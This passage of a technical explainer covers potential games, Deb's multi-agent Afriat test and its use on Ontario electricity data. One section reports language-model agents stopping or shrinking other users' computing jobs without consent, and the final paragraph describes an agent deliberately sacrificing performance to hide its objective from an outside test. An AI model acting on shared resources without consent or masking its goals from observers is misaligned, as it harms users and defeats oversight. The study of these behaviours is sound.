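The minorization-maximization method described earlier provably reaches a maximum of the potential under a version of the condition that allows for limits on actions. The remaining gap shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round. Agents can also split up each round's calculation and add noise to their messages to avoid revealing their preferences, but the method then converges only if the noise fades over time. Checking the condition for real people would require knowing how they perceive their rewards. Because the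 potential includes the misperceptions, the method would take the two people above to (3, 3), not to the team optimum.

### Separate agents for separate users

AI agents that act for different people have different rewards from the start. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single language-model agent serving several users with teams in which each user had an agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams of these models achieved 30% and 12%, respectively, when the agents could exchange messages, and 7% and 2% when they could not.

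The budget is a shared limit, like the capacity of the radio channel in the earlier example, and the teams had no price on it and no agreed order of priority. In a related setting, four users' agents competed to get software fixes merged before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best value, compared with 92% or 93% for the single agent. Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, and having a lead agent announce that the last fix would be dropped, raised the result to 97% for both models.

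Each user still had a separate agent after this change, so the conflict between users did not by itself cause the gap. The agents had lacked a common rule for whose job comes first. Conflict did appear in the computing-budget setting, where agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the total value does not capture everything users would object to.

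### Testing for a concave potential from outside

An observer often sees only what agents do. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether one agent's choices are consistent with maximizing some reward, without assuming a formula for that reward. *A testable model of consumption with externalities* (Deb, 2009) extends the test to several agents whose choices affect one another.

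The data cover T occasions. On occasion t the observer sees a list of prices pₜ, one for each good, and the amounts xᵢₜ that each agent i chose. For robots, the goods could be work on different tasks and the prices the energy each task takes per unit. Each agent could have chosen anything that cost no more than what it did choose, and it prefers more of each good to less. The observer does not see the rewards. Deb proved that the data fit a Nash equilibrium of a game with a concave potential exactly when there are numbers Vₜ and positive numbers λᵢₜ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

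Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + Σᵢ λᵢₜ pₜ · (xᵢₛ − xᵢₜ).

Vₜ is the potential on occasion t, and λᵢₜ is how much the potential would rise if agent i had one more unit to spend.

The inequalities are necessary because the slope of the potential is proportional to the prices at an agent's best affordable choice, and a concave function never rises above its tangent. They are sufficient because the observer can build a potential from any solution. Its value at a joint action is the smallest value, over all occasions t, of the right-hand side with that joint action in place of xₛ. This function is concave and increases with every amount, and under it no agent could have afforded a better choice than the one it made.

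Since the prices and choices are known, the inequalities are linear in V and λ, so the test is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. With N agents it has T² inequalities and (N + 1)T unknowns. The observer can require every λ to be at least 1, since multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution.

Take two agents and two occasions, with prices (1, 2) and then (2, 1). Both agents choose (0.1, 0.45) on the first occasion and (0.45, 0.1) on the second. Every choice costs exactly 1, but each agent buys more of whichever good is dearer. At the first prices the later choice would have cost 0.65, and at the second prices the earlier one would have cost 0.65, so every price term is −0.35. The inequalities become

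V₂ ≤ V₁ − 0.35(λ₁₁ + λ₂₁) and V₁ ≤ V₂ − 0.35(λ₁₂ + λ₂₂).

Each potential would have to be lower than the other, so the data fail.

Now suppose the second agent chooses (0.9, 0.05) and then (0.05, 0.9), buying mostly the cheaper good each time. The other bundle would have cost 1.85 each time, so its price terms are +0.85. With every λ equal to 1 and V₁ = V₂, both right-hand sides exceed the left by 0.5, and the data pass the test. The first agent's reversal no longer contradicts the model, because the second agent's behavior changed at the same time and may have changed what the goods were worth to the first. One potential that fits is the smaller of X₁ + 2X₂ and 2X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the total amounts of each good. This potential rewards a balanced total, so when one agent buys a lot of the cheaper good, the more expensive good becomes more useful.

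The observer may not need to know who bought what. In one of Deb's examples, with the same two price lists, two agents each spend 7 on both occasions, and together they buy (2, 6) and then (6, 2). However they split the first total, each agent's share would have cost at most 6.5 at the second prices, and the same holds in reverse, so every possible split fails the test. But when the observer knows only the totals, each agent's unknown amounts multiply the unknown λ's, so the test is no longer a linear program.

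Without the assumption of concavity, the test would reject almost nothing. For a single agent, no finite set of choices can reveal that a reward is not concave, because any choices that fit some increasing reward also fit a concave one. Deb showed that this is not true for several agents. The failing data above fit a game whose potential is not concave, so a failure rules out only concave potentials.

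### Real data and noisy data

Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, applied the test to electricity use in the ten zones of Ontario's power grid over 79 days from January 2014. The two goods were power used before noon and power used after noon, each at its average price for that half-day. No zone passed the single-agent test. Measurement noise could plausibly explain six of the failures, but explaining the other four, including Toronto's, would have required too much noise relative to the zones' consumption. As a group, the ten zones passed the multi-agent test with no allowance for noise. The researchers inferred from the potential they built that the zones preferred to use power in the first half of the day.

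They read this as a sign that the zones' decisions depend on one another, but the weather may be a simpler explanation. Cold weather can raise both demand and prices, which would make each zone seem to buy more because power is expensive. Since the same weather affects all zones, the other zones' consumption could act as a proxy for temperature, which the potential leaves out.

For noisy measurements, Gharehshiran and colleagues loosen the inequalities by adding Φ times the sum of the agents' λ's to each right-hand side, and find the smallest Φ that lets the data pass. They then calculate the probability that noise alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large, and reject the model only if it is below a chosen level, such as 5%. This keeps the chance of rejecting agents that do fit the model below the chosen level.

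In the failing example, the smallest Φ is 0.35. If each recorded amount has a random error with standard deviation 0.02, noise almost never produces such a discrepancy, and the observer rejects the model. If the standard deviation is 0.05, noise does so more than a fifth of the time, and the observer cannot reject the model.

The test does not control the opposite error, accepting agents that don't fit the model. An observer who can set the prices can search for prices that make this error less likely, and Gharehshiran and colleagues give an algorithm for doing so.

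### What a pass does not prove

Agents can pass the test without cooperating or even taking notice of one another. If each agent maximizes a concave reward that depends only on its own choices, the sum of those rewards is a concave potential, so they always pass. A pass also does not show that the agents decide separately, because a single planner maximizing the reconstructed potential over all the agents' budgets at once could have made the same choices.

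A whole group can pass the test because of one consistent agent. If one agent's choices satisfy the single-agent inequalities with room to spare, the observer can make every other agent's λ close to zero, and the data pass whatever the others did. In the example, the second agent passes on its own by a margin of 0.85, so the first could have chosen at random. This cannot explain the Ontario result, because every zone there failed alone. Krishnamurthy proposes detecting malicious agents near a field of sensors by testing whether their movements fit a concave potential game, on the assumption that harmless agents move at random. But a group with one purposeful member and many random ones could also pass. Comparing the result with how often randomly generated choices pass at the same prices would show how strong the evidence from a pass is.

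Agents with badly weighted rewards can also pass the test, because it checks only whether some concave potential exists. Robots that triple the penalty on their own effort, for example, still act to increase such a potential. To find out whether that potential is the team's reward, the observer has to know the team's reward and compare the robots' choices with its optimum.

An agent that knows about the test can also manipulate it. Krishnamurthy describes a radar designed to hide its objective from an adversary. It gives up a little performance each time by choosing responses that bring its true reward closer to failing Afriat's single-agent inequalities, so the adversary has less reason to pick out that reward from the many that fit. In his numerical examples, small losses of performance masked the objective substantially.
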